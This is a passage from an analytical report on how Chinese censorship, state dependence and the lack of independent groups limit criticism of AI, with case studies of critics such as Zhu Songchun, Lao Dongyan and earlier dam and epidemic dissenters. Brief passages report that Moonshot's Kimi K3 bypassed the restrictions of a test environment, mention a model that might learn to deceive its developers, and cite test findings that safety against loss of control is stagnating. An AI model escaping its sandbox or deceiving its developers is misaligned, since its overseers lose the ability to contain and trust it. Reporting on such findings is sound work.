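The sources were much less willing to discuss China's role. US-China competition came up in 43% of them, nearly always in passing. The share was 60% among sources covering *AI 2027* but 18% among those covering Amodei's essay, probably because the race is the plot of *AI 2027*, whereas an editor can remove China from Amodei's essay without weakening the argument. Even so, AI Era, a WeChat account with millions of followers, published a shortened timeline of *AI 2027* that omitted China.

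The clearest case is the near-complete translation of Amodei's essay that the financial news provider Wall Street News published. Amodei warns that authoritarian governments could misuse AI to make their power permanent, and then singles out the Chinese Communist Party, which he thinks has a clear path to an "AI-enabled totalitarian nightmare". Wall Street News kept the general warning but cut the paragraph that names the Party, so readers could not learn from the translation that Amodei had their own government in mind.

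Other publishers reached the same result with smaller changes. A headhunting firm's translation replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". Another outlet wrote about "misuse for seizing power" without saying who would misuse AI.

Contributors or editors probably made most of these cuts, for the reasons Duff gives. Duff adds that tech readers may find geopolitics less interesting than new technology, which could explain why many short summaries leave China out. It does not explain the Wall Street News translation, because someone who translated almost an entire essay is unlikely to have skipped that one paragraph for lack of interest.

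The study could only include articles that were still online. Angry commentaries that platforms had already blocked would not be among the 61, so the true share of neutral articles may be below 85%. All the sources also discuss American texts, so the sample cannot show how censors would treat a Chinese author's attack on a Chinese laboratory.

### Deleted articles about AI

A few AI articles are known to have been removed. Wang lists three subjects on which the state has censored articles: calls for the government to allow foreign AI tools, questions about whether China was becoming an "AI island" cut off from the rest of the world, and warnings that widespread use of AI in creative industries would lower the quality of work. Wang does not explain what in each article provoked the censors.

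The removal of the articles about foreign tools and the "AI island" is easier to explain, because their subject leads directly to the controls that separate China's internet from the rest of the world. The removal of criticism about creative quality is more surprising, because the platforms have the same complaint. Yicai Global's *WeChat Bans AI-Generated Posts as Human Content Creators Get Pushed Aside* reports that Toutiao, ByteDance's news app, removed more than 2.6 million pieces of low-quality AI content in a year. The reason may be that a platform can blame bad content on individual users, whereas the removed article attributed it to the widespread use of AI, which is government policy.

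Officials also promote the writing they want. Colville noticed in *China Chatbot 08* (October 2024) that state media were emphasising practical achievements, such as a model that improves oil and gas production. Lingua Sinica's *AI for Human Propaganda* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the CAC helped organise a media forum on using AI to make and spread "positive energy", the Party's term for uplifting content.

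The CAC also protects companies from some kinds of criticism. In early 2024 it announced a campaign against false information that discredits businesses and entrepreneurs, as Global Times reported. The campaign covered business in general and legitimately targeted people who extort companies by threatening bad publicity. But an engineer with incomplete evidence would have reason to worry about accusing a named AI developer of carelessness.

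### What research on censorship predicts

King, Pan and Roberts gave the best-known account of what Chinese censors look for. For their 2013 study, they collected more than 11 million posts from nearly 1,400 social media services before censors could remove them, then checked later which had disappeared. Posts that attacked leaders or policies disappeared about as often as posts that praised them. Censors concentrated on posts that might bring people together in person, such as posts about a protest, even when those posts supported the government. They also removed a great deal of pornography and criticism of the censors themselves. Their 2014 experiment, which assigned the content of posts at random, supported the main result.

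Later researchers have qualified this account. Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky argued in 2019 that some of the apparent tolerance for criticism came from topics on which the government had asked for public comment. Miller's work on Weibo shows that a deletion, or the lack of one, may reflect a company's interests rather than the state's. Mary Gallagher and Miller then studied which users platforms report to the authorities. According to Batke and Edelson's summary of that 2021 study, a post's topic mattered less than its author's influence and how widely people were sharing it. The original research also relies mostly on data from before August 2014, when the CAC took charge of online content.

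If the 2013 findings still hold, a gloomy forecast about jobs or an essay predicting human extinction should be fairly safe from removal, but a post urging laid-off workers to gather outside an AI company should not be. A case from September's archive fits this prediction, although it did not involve AI. A car-lamp manufacturer in Changzhou told 107 new employees to resign or move to the production line, and they resisted together. The company apologised and raised its compensation offer, but two articles about the dispute disappeared.

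The deleted AI articles fit the 2013 theory less well. Calls for access to foreign tools may count as criticism of the censors, which King, Pan and Roberts found to be off limits. But an essay about the quality of creative work has no obvious link to protest or censorship. The same September batch included a WeChat article about Beijing's new drone rules, and the China Digital Times editors described the article as mild in tone. The theory therefore seems not to cover the removal of articles that calmly question a technology policy the state has already chosen, a kind of removal that matters for AI.

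### Which topics are tolerated

The table ranks AI topics from most to least tolerated. The order is approximate, because it rests on a small number of documented cases.

| Topic | What gets published | What gets cut or removed |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Economists' forecasts, state newspaper editorials, court cases | Probably accounts of workers acting together |
| Extinction and loss of control | Translations and summaries of foreign essays, scientists' warnings | No deletions among the cases described here |
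| Quality of AI content | Platforms' own complaints | Articles that blame widespread use of AI |
| US-China rivalry | Brief mentions in a minority of summaries | Passages that name the Party as a threat |
| Access to foreign AI | Little | Calls to allow foreign tools, articles on the "AI island" |
| State surveillance | Very little | Lao Dongyan's posts |

Job loss became a top subject only recently. When Chen Deli of DeepSeek raised it in November 2025, it was still seen as a subject that Beijing preferred to keep out of public view. In June 2026, *Workers' Daily*, the newspaper of the official trade union federation, published an editorial on how to build a strong "dam" for workers' rights. *China's Workers' Daily calls for AI labour protections* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the editorial called for stronger oversight of algorithms and argued that automation meant only to cut jobs should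 not be left to the market alone.

Chinese economists are at least as worried. In *China's AI Jobs Problem*, Farquharson (2026) finds that nearly all of them expect AI to hurt employment and incomes in the near term. Many fear a vicious circle in which displaced workers spend less, companies earn less, and managers replace still more workers to save money. Several also doubt that the state can pay for enough retraining and social security, and one warns that the necessary reforms could take ten to twenty years. On social media, people who have tried the new jobs the state promotes, such as labelling data for AI models, describe low pay and repetitive work.

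On October 23, 2026, the State Council partly addressed this concern in guidelines telling local governments to be careful about how widely, heavily and quickly AI is introduced in industries that employ many workers. Farquharson notes that no authoritative policymaking body had previously made such a clear call to slow adoption. Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* reports that companies should also give affected staff advance notice and help them move to new roles. The government still wants AI to spread quickly in most of the economy, and the guidelines do not mention slowing the development of more capable models.

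The scholars Yicai Global quotes all work for state institutions, including the Central Party School, and their advice is constructive. Wei Qijia, a researcher under the state planning agency, said China should neither exaggerate AI's effect on jobs nor avoid the problem. Critics who stay within these bounds can say that AI will put millions out of work and that the government is not ready.

Criticism of surveillance is among the least tolerated. It can attract censorship even when no crowd or foreign connection is involved, as the deletion of Lao's posts shows.

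The limits on writing about extinction risk are much closer to those on job loss than to those on surveillance. *The Paper*, a state-owned outlet, covered two of the four Western essays. When Xue Lan and Yi Zeng joined Bernie Sanders's panel in April 2026, several Chinese sites carried a commentary that stressed Sanders's fears about extinction and his proposal for an international treaty. Duff concludes that the state has no coherent narrative about transformative AI. That leaves writers some room to discuss extinction risk, but state media do not campaign on it as *Workers' Daily* did on jobs.

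The authorities' tolerance may depend partly on audience size. Only six of Duff's 61 sources passed 100,000 views, and even that is a small audience in a country with over a billion internet users. Gallagher and Miller's findings suggest that the authorities would pay closer attention if a Chinese writer with a large following turned extinction risk into a popular cause.

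## Why researchers, companies and independent groups rarely speak out

Most people who build AI in China write nothing critical about it, so censors have little to remove. They depend on the state for grants, licences and permission to travel, and almost no independent organisations exist to help them if they want to object. Some may not want to object, because they see their job as building models.

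### Academic careers

The Chinese state pays for most university research and controls much of what academic careers depend on. Party bodies choose the heads of the leading universities, and state ministries and foundations award the main grants and talent titles.

The Ministry of Education's 2018 rules of conduct forbid university teachers to say anything, in class or elsewhere, that harms the authority of the Party's central leadership or goes against Party policy. A university can exclude a teacher who commits even a minor breach from promotion, awards, talent programmes and grant applications for at least two years.

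A general warning about loss of control is unlikely to break these rules, since Xi has given one himself. A professor who called the "AI+" plan reckless would take a greater risk, because the plan is official policy. It is unclear how often universities punish comments about AI. They may rarely need to, because a young researcher who must apply for a new grant every few years has good reason to avoid the subject.

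The rules matter less to people who already have the titles. That may be one reason the best-known Chinese commentators on AI risk are so senior, though journalists and conference organisers also prefer famous speakers.

### Permission to travel

China has long restricted foreign travel by prominent university researchers, nuclear scientists and executives of state companies. In 2025 and 2026 it reportedly extended similar limits to private AI companies:

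- In March 2025, the authorities advised leading AI founders and researchers not to visit the United States. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* gives the reasons as fears of data leaks, technology theft and poaching of staff.
- By May 2026, some founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before any trip abroad. According to Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent* (2026), officials chose people for their importance to the country and not just for their rank or employer. Some engineers had previously only had to report their plans.
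- On September 15, 2026, a new State Council regulation took effect. In a translation by the newsletter Sinocism, it lets ministries stop citizens from leaving if they have broken technology export rules in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security.
- Later that month, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, a summary for the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, adds that it is unclear whether this applies to the families of everyone under restriction.

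Only the regulation is a public document. Bloomberg reported the approval requirements, citing unnamed sources, and the industry ministry did not answer its questions. Other outlets have repeated the story without independently confirming it.

The regulation also does not create the approval system that Bloomberg describes. Song and Guan (2026), writing for the law firm Han Kun, say that it applies only to people who have committed a violation, and that officials may not stop someone from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer. They distinguish exit bans, which border officers enforce, from an organisation's internal rules on travel approval. The reported limits on AI staff look more like an extension of such internal rules, which state companies often enforce by keeping their executives' passports.

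These limits appear intended to keep technology and talent in China. None of these reports mentions speech, but the limits probably discourage it too. Officials who approve trips can influence who attends meetings abroad, so an engineer who hopes to travel has a reason not to annoy them. Song and Guan also advise companies to consider whether a conversation could count as exporting controlled technology. An engineer who wanted to tell foreign colleagues about a dangerous capability might worry about that too.

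### Licences, state money and procurement

Companies need the state's goodwill too. If a developer announced that its own model might deceive people, the CAC would have a reason to delay the security assessment required before a public launch.

The state is also becoming an investor. The technology writer Afra Wang (2026), in *Mandate of AI*, reports that a state fund set up to finance the chip industry was the lead investor when DeepSeek was valued at $50 billion. The fund had never before invested in a company that builds large models. (Afra Wang is a different person from Yaqiu Wang, who wrote about the missing resistance to AI in China.)

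State-owned companies and local governments buy AI products, and the state also influences what AI companies buy. One founder told Afra Wang that the company was required to buy Huawei chips but did not use them. This is a single anecdote, so it doesn't establish how common the practice is. But a company that buys chips only to satisfy officials is unlikely to start a public argument with them about safety.

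This dependence does not seem to extend to every decision. Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher, visited the laboratories with Afra Wang and described the trip in *Notes from inside China's AI labs* (2026) for the newsletter Interconnects. He heard many mentions of government interest and help, but no hint that top leaders were influencing technical choices about the models.

### What founders learned from Jack Ma and Manus

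Two cases have taught Chinese founders to be careful, although neither involved a warning about AI.

On October 24, 2020, Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, spoke to bankers and regulators in Shanghai. As Elegant and Chandler (2020) report in *Jack Ma is the poster child of Chinese tech*, Ma complained that "outdated supervision" was stifling innovation and said that Chinese banks had a "pawnshop mentality". Days later the authorities suspended the stock market listing of Ant Group, Ma's financial technology company. The listing, worth an estimated $34.5 billion, could have been the largest in history. Ma then disappeared from public view.

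Ma kept a low profile for several years after the speech, but Yaqiu Wang overstates this in calling it a "five-year disappearance". Caixin Global (2021) reports that he took part in an online event for rural teachers on January 20, 2021, about three months after the speech. His most prominent return came in February 2025, at a symposium that Xi held for entrepreneurs. Even then, the University of Technology Sydney's *What does Jack Ma's return to the spotlight mean?* reports that he was not among the speakers and that Chinese media barely covered his attendance.

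Ma's speech may not have been the only reason for Ant's troubles. Regulators were already trying to rein in the company, and observers saw the suspension partly as an attempt to humble a business that had grown too powerful. But Ma lost a huge listing within days of criticising the regulators in public, and few other founders would want to take the same risk, whatever the reason for the suspension.

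The second case is Manus, a company that makes AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for users. Manus started in China and moved to Singapore. In December 2025, Meta announced that it was buying Manus for $2 billion. Chinese officials began an investigation. In March 2026, they barred two co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China, as The Next Web reports in *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026).

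On April 27, China's main planning agency blocked the sale in a one-line statement. The Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) attributes the decision to apparent concern about the transfer of advanced technology. By early September, Manus was operating independently again under its original founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). It is unclear whether Xiao and Ji may now travel.

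The Manus founders are not known to have criticised anyone, and the dispute was about who would own their technology. But the case showed other founders that moving a company to Singapore does not put its staff beyond Beijing's reach, which anyone hoping to relocate and then speak freely would have to consider.

Yaqiu Wang argues that founders have learned from such cases not to appear too independent. This is plausible and would explain why Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek rarely gives interviews. But it is hard to confirm, because a founder who had learned this would be unlikely to say so in public.

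### Two accounts of the same laboratories

Lambert and Afra Wang visited almost every major Chinese AI laboratory over nine days in spring 2026. Both noticed that the researchers had little to say about how AI might change society, but the two visitors gave different explanations.

Lambert's first explanation was temperament. The researchers seemed humble, absorbed in their work and willing to do unglamorous tasks that improved the model. Far fewer of them than of their American counterparts had opinions about AI's economic effects or long-term risks. When Lambert raised such questions, they seemed confused, as if these were not matters for them. Many of the model builders were still students, and China has no equivalent of the long American podcasts that turn scientists into celebrities.

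Afra Wang agreed with the observation but thought the explanation relied on a stereotype about Chinese engineers. Wang argued that while company leaders in Silicon Valley claim the right to say what AI is for, in China the state decides that, and companies are among its instruments. In Wang's view, researchers therefore leave questions about jobs, inequality and the meaning of human life to the state and the academic institutions it funds.

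Wang also noticed that the researchers gave similar answers. When the visitors asked about artificial general intelligence, people at different laboratories said they wanted AI to replace them. Founders of robotics companies said they wanted robots to solve the labour shortage. Wang took this as caution, since it is safest to describe a future that fits the state's plans when speaking to foreigners who are taking notes.

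Lambert soon moved closer to this view. On May 7 he corrected a passage that had attributed the researchers' reticence to "extreme humility", writing instead that they grew up in a system that does not encourage debate about how society should be organised. The two accounts still differ on whether researchers keep their opinions to themselves or never formed any.

The visits alone can't show whether researchers are cautious or uninterested, because both kinds would give similar answers in a company meeting room. Lambert found that researchers also shrugged off questions about their companies' business, which are much less politically sensitive. That suggests they simply specialise. But Wang points out that the founders of DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have all said publicly that they are building artificial general intelligence. Their staff must have thought about it, so their uniform modesty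 in front of foreigners looks more like caution.

Better evidence would come from situations in which upbringing and incentives point in different directions:

- **Anonymous surveys.** If researchers still had no opinions when nobody could identify them, that would support Lambert. If many turned out to have strong views, it would support Wang.
- **Chinese researchers at American laboratories.** They had the same education but work under different incentives. If they signed open letters about as often as their American colleagues, upbringing would be a poor explanation. People who emigrate may be unusual, however, and many have relatives in China.
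- **Changes in policy.** The State Council's October 2026 guidelines made it more acceptable to argue for slower adoption of AI. If laboratory staff soon began to discuss the subject, they had probably been waiting for permission.

A reader who claimed to work at one of the laboratories gave a mixed answer in the comments on Lambert's article, writing that broader perspectives in Chinese AI are often "overwhelmed by a pure engineering mindset and also by power".

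### The missing organisations

In the United States, a researcher can take a concern to a digital rights group, a union, a lawyer or a reporter. Yaqiu Wang argues that China has few such organisations because the government has systematically dismantled them since Xi came to power in 2012.

Chinese law makes it hard to start new independent groups. Charities and advocacy groups generally have to register with the authorities, and many also need an official body to sponsor them. Since January 2017 a separate law has governed foreign non-governmental organisations. To open an office in mainland China, they must find an approved Chinese sponsor and register with the police, and they may not take part in or fund political activities. Chinese groups may not accept money from a foreign organisation that has neither registered nor filed its activities with the police. An American foundation would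 therefore have no legal way to fund a Chinese campaign against a government AI project.

Workers can't form an independent union, because the only legal union is the Party-led All-China Federation of Trade Unions. The federation's newspaper called for protection from automation in June 2026, but that demand came from inside the state.

Lawyers have had particular reason for caution since July 2015, when police began a nationwide operation against human rights lawyers and activists. They detained or questioned about 300 people, some of whom later went to prison. Lawsuits like those American parents have brought against chatbot companies over their children's suicides need lawyers willing to take on powerful opponents. Investigative reporters are also scarce, partly because China bars private investors from financing original news-gathering online.

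Surveillance also makes speaking out harder. Yaqiu Wang notes that activists have to find one another, communicate and meet, and that facial recognition and predictive policing make each step more visible to the state. People who object to surveillance are therefore especially exposed when they try to organise.

These limits affect even researchers who never think of joining a campaign. An engineer who believes a laboratory is being careless has nobody independent to check the claim, pay for legal advice or help if the employer retaliates.

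### Concordia AI

Concordia AI, a social enterprise, is China's closest equivalent to an independent watchdog for frontier AI. It tests models, surveys Chinese safety research and organises meetings between Chinese and foreign experts. It is less closely tied to the government than CnAISDA.

Concordia AI's most critical work is the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tests and compares named models. In May 2026, the group reported in its *AI Safety in China* newsletter that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control "stagnates". In an August update, it said that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

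Concordia published these unwelcome findings under its own name. It had launched the latest version of the platform in July at WAIC, the same conference that Xi addressed. Officials almost certainly knew about the project, so they evidently tolerate it.

It probably helps that the criticism takes the form of test results, which identify faults that a developer can fix. The results do not address whether the government should have allowed the product or whether China should be building such systems at all. DeepSeek even commissioned an assessment from Concordia, and The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) notes that Chinese standards explicitly allow developers to hire outside assessors.

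Concordia sometimes comes closer to questioning policy. In September 2026 it published an article called "China is open-sourcing its best AI models. Is that safe?" The question was sensitive because Beijing supports the open release of models. But the article was in English on Substack, an American platform, and its subtitle described it as an account of how China weighs the risks and benefits. The article is therefore weak evidence of what Concordia could publish in Chinese for a mass audience.

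Concordia also has relationships to protect. Zhou Bowen and Xue Lan took part in its 2026 forum at WAIC, and its assessments are easier to carry out when developers cooperate. It would probably lose some of this cooperation if it campaigned against a state-backed laboratory. That gives it a reason to stick to testing, though it does not make its test results unreliable.

### What a worried employee can do

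On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Fortune (2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon left two months before his shares would have vested, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, so he gave up money to speak.

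People who still worked at Anthropic supported Coxon. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, publicly said Coxon was right. Such warnings had become fairly common in the American industry. HCAMag's *Anthropic researcher quits, warning AI could 'kill us all'* reports that more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a July 2026 letter about the risk that AI progress could outrun people's ability to control it. Anthropic's chief executive also signed the letter.

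No employee of a leading Chinese laboratory is known to have resigned and issued a warning like Coxon's. Company culture partly explains the difference, since Coxon's former colleagues could agree with him without contradicting their chief executive. A Chinese employee would lack that support and would get no encouragement from Beijing, which dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown as fearmongering.

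China's rules for whistleblowers direct their reports to the state. The Cybersecurity Law lets anyone report a threat to network security and requires officials to keep the person's identity confidential. In 2019 the State Council told government departments to set up whistleblower schemes, with large rewards and strict protection for insiders who report serious violations or major hidden dangers. The 2023 measures on generative AI let users complain to regulators about services that break the rules.

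These channels would suit an employee who discovered that a public chatbot was producing illegal content. They are less useful to someone who fears that an unreleased model is learning to deceive its developers, because the 2023 measures do not cover unreleased models. The rules also do not protect a person who goes to the press because the regulator did nothing.

Anonymous posting is also risky. Chinese platforms must verify their users' identities, so the authorities can usually trace an author. Foreign platforms such as X are blocked in mainland China, and people need special software to reach them. The reader who replied to Lambert wrote in English on a foreign site and did not name a laboratory or describe an incident. Nobody has verified the reader's identity. A more specific accusation would be more useful but would make its author easier to find.

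Outsiders can reveal some of what a whistleblower would, because many Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to download and test. Foreign testers, for example, disclosed that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had bypassed the restrictions of a test environment in August 2026, although sources disagree on whether the tester was the UK AI Security Institute, as The Straits Times reports. But outsiders usually can't test a model until it is public, and their tests can't show what the company's staff already knew.

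## What happens to individual technical critics

Two Chinese academics have publicly criticised the country's handling of AI and run into trouble afterwards. Zhu Songchun, who heads a prominent AI institute in Beijing, complained in 2025 that the sector was full of hype. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, has opposed facial recognition since 2019 and attacked a planned national online ID in 2024. Neither warned about loss of control of AI, and no Chinese scientist is known to have suffered for such a warning. Both cases are recent, so it is too early to say who was right. Older disputes over dams, epidemics, nuclear power and climate have clearer outcomes and better show when criticism changes policy.

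### Zhu Songchun

On March 29, 2025, Zhu spoke at the Zhongguancun Forum, an annual showcase for Chinese technology in Beijing. He was dean of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit tied to Peking University. He sat on the national committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a body that advises the government.

Zhu said in a speech that China's AI sector was exciting on the surface but chaotic in substance. Colville, writing for the China Media Project, recounts the speech from a detailed summary by Tencent Technology, a commercial news outlet. Zhu blamed journalists for exaggerating what AI could do, and officials who did not understand the technology for making policy under pressure from a misinformed public. He called six celebrated large language model start-ups overvalued, risky and so far unprofitable. He argued that China's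 main obstacle was its own limited understanding, not foreign technology restrictions, and that it would always be a follower if it kept copying the American approach.

Zhu wanted more basic research into the nature of intelligence. He had argued for this in a speech at Peking University, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated. In CSET's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, he recommends that China pursue several routes at once, including models of human cognition and methods that need little data. His institute works on such alternatives, so he had a professional interest in the argument.

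Tencent Technology, the business magazine Caixin and *The Paper* all reported the March speech, but the state news agency Xinhua and the *People's Daily* did not. Xinhua's four reporters at the forum wrote about robots that served coffee and performed backflips. On April 15, a Peking University institute responsible for international cultural exchange published a "clarification" on Zhu's behalf. It said that some media had misrepresented what he said at a "closed-door media communication meeting".

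Colville infers that Zhu's speech had drawn unwelcome attention from the authorities and that somebody had made him regret it. The timing makes this plausible, and it is odd that an institute for cultural exchange corrected a speech about language models. But nobody has published an order from the authorities or an account from Zhu. He may have asked for the clarification after offending six companies and many of his colleagues, or the reports may have contained errors.

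Scepticism about AI was permitted that month. Fu (2025), in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, quotes Sun Weimin, the CAC's chief engineer, as saying that large models were overhyped and still far from being real production tools. The Chinese report Fu cites is dated April 16, one day after Zhu's clarification. Mei Hong, a former president of the China Computer Federation, had earlier complained about exaggerated success stories. A few days after the clarification, Caixin wrote that the robots in a Beijing half-marathon had staggered along the course and only six of the 21 had finished.

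If anyone pressured Zhu, it was therefore probably not because of his low opinion of language models. He had gone further than Sun by blaming the media and the officials who promote AI. In March 2024, the CAC had told online media to produce "positive propaganda" about Chinese achievements, so Zhu was in effect criticising journalists for doing what the regulator had asked.

Zhu's career seems to have suffered little. In November 2025, Fu still described him as dean of the institute and director of a state-backed programme to develop artificial general intelligence.

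There is no clear evidence that Zhu's speech changed policy. In July 2025, Xi asked a conference on cities whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and new energy vehicles. Fu takes this as a sign that the leadership was listening to sceptics. However, Xi was objecting to duplicated investment, a problem that Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had raised around the time of that spring's legislative session, while Zhu had mainly asked for a different research strategy. The "AI+" plan that followed in August focused on spreading existing AI through the economy, and Fu notes that Chinese developers kept releasing new language models with little commercial use.

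### Lao Dongyan

Lao's case is longer and includes a success. On October 31, 2019, after reading that the Beijing subway planned to screen passengers with facial recognition, she published an essay on WeChat. In *The hidden worries of facial recognition technology*, Lao (2019) recalls that her first reaction was "this is crazy". A commentary on the website of *Guangming Daily*, a Party newspaper, had just compared the technology to the ancient practice of tattooing criminals' faces. Lao's argument was more political. In passages quoted in *Lao Dongyan*, a China Digital Times profile, she writes that any personal data a company holds is in effect under the government's control, and that the people who control it have "their own selfish desires and weaknesses".

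In March 2020, Lao found posters in the lifts of her Beijing housing compound telling residents to submit facial data for a new entry system. TechNode's *Face recognition is creeping Chinese netizens out* (2020) retells what happened next from a Chinese magazine profile. Lao shared her research in a chat group of nearly 500 residents, then sent the property managers and the neighbourhood committee a legal opinion that collecting the data without consent was illegal. Local officials invited her to a meeting, where they seemed mainly worried about their own legal risk. In the end, they offered residents a key card, ID registration or a phone app as alternatives.

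Lao was part of a wider campaign that the state partly supported. In November 2020, a Hangzhou court ordered a safari park to delete the facial data of Guo Bing, another law professor, and pay him 1,038 yuan, about $160. That autumn, Hangzhou drafted a ban on compulsory face scans in housing compounds, and Nanjing told property sales offices to remove their facial recognition systems. The state broadcaster CCTV ran three programmes on personal data. In the state-run Global Times article *Facial recognition systems boycotted at some Chinese cities' residential communities*, an interviewee welcomed the Hangzhou draft but called it far from perfect, because it was only a regional law and covered only property management.

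Her position worsened once she turned to the government's own surveillance during the pandemic:

- On January 29, 2022, she wrote on Weibo that the authorities did everything "in the name of security or social stability". The post disappeared within 20 minutes, according to CCAS, an Indian research centre on China.
- In May 2022, she objected to Beijing's decision to link public transport tickets with the health app that controlled people's movements. Censors deleted a post that included the line "I'm human, not a zoo animal". Two days later she posted again and tagged the Supreme People's Court, as FORUM-ASIA's *China* records.
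- In September 2022, a month before a Party congress, her entire Weibo account was suddenly empty. It had more than 400,000 followers. Chen, in *Another China policy critic vanishes from social media ahead of party congress*, a report for the South China Morning Post, could not establish how or why this happened, and Lao declined to comment.

The government abandoned most of its pandemic controls that December, after street protests, a fast-spreading variant and heavy economic losses. Lao had opposed those controls, but nothing suggests that her posts influenced the decision.

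Her best-known clash was over draft rules for a national "cyber ID", which the Ministry of Public Security and the CAC published on July 26, 2024. Users give their identity documents and a face scan to a police-run app and receive a code for logging in to other services. The agencies presented this as a way to stop private companies from collecting so much personal data. Lao replied on Weibo that "the real purpose is to control people's behavior on the Internet", and compared the system to the pandemic health app. If the cyber ID became compulsory, the state could cut a person off from every platform at once by cancelling one code.

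Lao had 800,000 followers by then. Biometric Update's *China censors online criticism of digital ID plan*, which draws on the South China Morning Post, reports that government-aligned online communities attacked her. The post then disappeared, and Weibo muted her for 90 days. The stated reason was that she had broken "relevant rules", according to International Business Times UK's *Surveillance on Steroids*. Yaqiu Wang says state media also attacked Lao, but does not name an outlet.

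Other critics fared similarly or worse. CHRD and ARTICLE 19's *China's Draft Internet ID Measure Threatens to Tighten Online Censorship* (2025) describes how Weibo blocked searches for terms such as "national Internet ID" and permanently suspended a philosophy professor over a critical essay. The East is Read's *Beijing's online ID initiative ignites debate* reports that an essay by Zhao Hong, a law professor at Peking University, disappeared while the newsletter was translating it. Zhao had called the plan a form of "licensing internet access". Xinhua published an interview in which researchers from state institutes rebutted that phrase, while censors were removing the argument elsewhere.

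The removal of Lao's posts and her muting on Weibo are well documented, but who decided on them is less certain. The timing and breadth of the removals point to official instructions, but Weibo could have acted on its own. Like Zhu, Lao kept her job. She was posting on Weibo again by November 2025, when she defended Zhao Hong in an unrelated controversy over drug offenders' records.

The cyber ID went ahead with modest changes. Huang (2025) writes in *New Rules Issued for Online Identity Verification*, a Caixin report, that the ministry received more than 17,000 suggestions and called the differing opinions "normal". The final rules, in force since July 15, 2025, state more clearly that use is voluntary. But the draft had already called it voluntary, and critics had doubted that it would remain so. Some users have since complained that they had no choice. Lao's central objection, that the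 police should not run such a system at all, had no effect.

The consultation began only after the police ministry had filed patents for a network ID in 2015 and 2016 and launched a pilot service in June 2023, according to a China Media Project timeline. More than 80 apps began trials within days of the draft's release. By May 2025, six million people had applied for the credentials.

National policy on facial recognition did come closer to Lao's view. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025) require apps and websites to offer another way to verify identity, much as Lao's compound had done five years earlier. They also broadly exempt research and the training of AI models. The law firm Baker McKenzie's briefing *China* (2025) notes that regulators revised their 2023 draft partly to avoid restraining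 the technology too much. Lao helped make the issue prominent, but nobody has shown that the regulators were responding to her.

Lao therefore won in 2020 and lost in 2024. Her opponents in 2020 were a property manager and a neighbourhood office that were afraid of breaking the law, and the system she objected to was still being installed. In 2024 she faced two central bodies, one of which supervises the platform she was writing on. By then she was also much better known, and her pandemic posts had already marked her as a critic of the government.

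### Two dams

In 1955, China's legislature approved a plan for the Yellow River that included a large Soviet-designed dam at Sanmenxia. The river carries an enormous amount of silt, but the designers assumed that soil conservation upstream would soon reduce it. Huang Wanli, a hydraulic engineer at Tsinghua who had trained in the United States, thought this was unrealistic. He predicted that the reservoir would trap the silt, the riverbed upstream would rise, and the Wei River, a tributary, would flood farmland in Shaanxi province.

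At an official meeting of about 70 experts in June 1957, Huang alone opposed building the dam at all. When he lost, he asked the builders to at least leave the outlets at its base open so that silt could wash through, but they sealed the outlets with concrete.

The reservoir began to fill in 1960. Within two years, silt had raised the riverbed so much that floods threatened the plain around Xi'an. Shaanxi's leaders pressed Beijing for changes, and engineers spent years digging tunnels and reopening the outlets, which meant giving up much of the planned electricity. The state had adopted Huang's fallback proposal, but this did not help him. The Party had labelled him a "rightist" in a political campaign that began the same month as the 1957 meeting, and the label stayed until 1980. He was labelled partly because of the dam and partly because he had published a satirical story about officials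 who flattered their superiors.

The Three Gorges Dam on the Yangtze had an even longer history of dissent. Li Rui, a senior hydropower official, argued against it in front of Mao in January 1958. Mao put the project off and made Li one of his secretaries. Li fell from power the following year over a different dispute. When planners revived the dam in the 1980s, the government had 412 experts study its feasibility, and nine of them refused to sign the results. In early 1989 the journalist Dai Qing published *Yangtze! Yangtze!*, a collection of interviews and essays in which senior scientists and officials criticised the project. That spring the government announced a delay of several years.

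After the army crushed the Tiananmen protests in June 1989, the authorities jailed Dai for ten months and banned the book. On April 3, 1992, the legislature approved the dam by 1,767 votes to 177, with 664 abstentions. Almost a third of those voting declined to support it, although the legislature normally approves government proposals almost unanimously. Construction began in 1994, and the project displaced more than a million people.

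The critics may still have improved the dam. Pan Jiazheng, an engineer who had helped lead the feasibility study, later said that the dam's opponents had contributed the most to it, because they forced its supporters to examine problems such as silt more carefully. In 2011 the State Council acknowledged that the dam had caused serious problems with resettlement, the environment and landslides, all of which critics had warned about.

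### Li Wenliang and He Zuoxiu

On December 30, 2019, Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital, told a private WeChat group of former classmates that several patients had an illness like SARS, the coronavirus disease that had killed hundreds of people in China in 2003. He asked them to warn their families but not to share the message further. Screenshots circulated anyway, and on January 3 police made Li sign a statement that he had spread untrue information.

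Li opposed no policy and was speaking in private, so this was not technical dissent as defined here, but the police still treated it as a threat to public order. On January 20, Zhong Nanshan, a famous lung specialist whom the national health authorities had sent to Wuhan, publicly confirmed that the virus passed between people. The city went into lockdown three days later.

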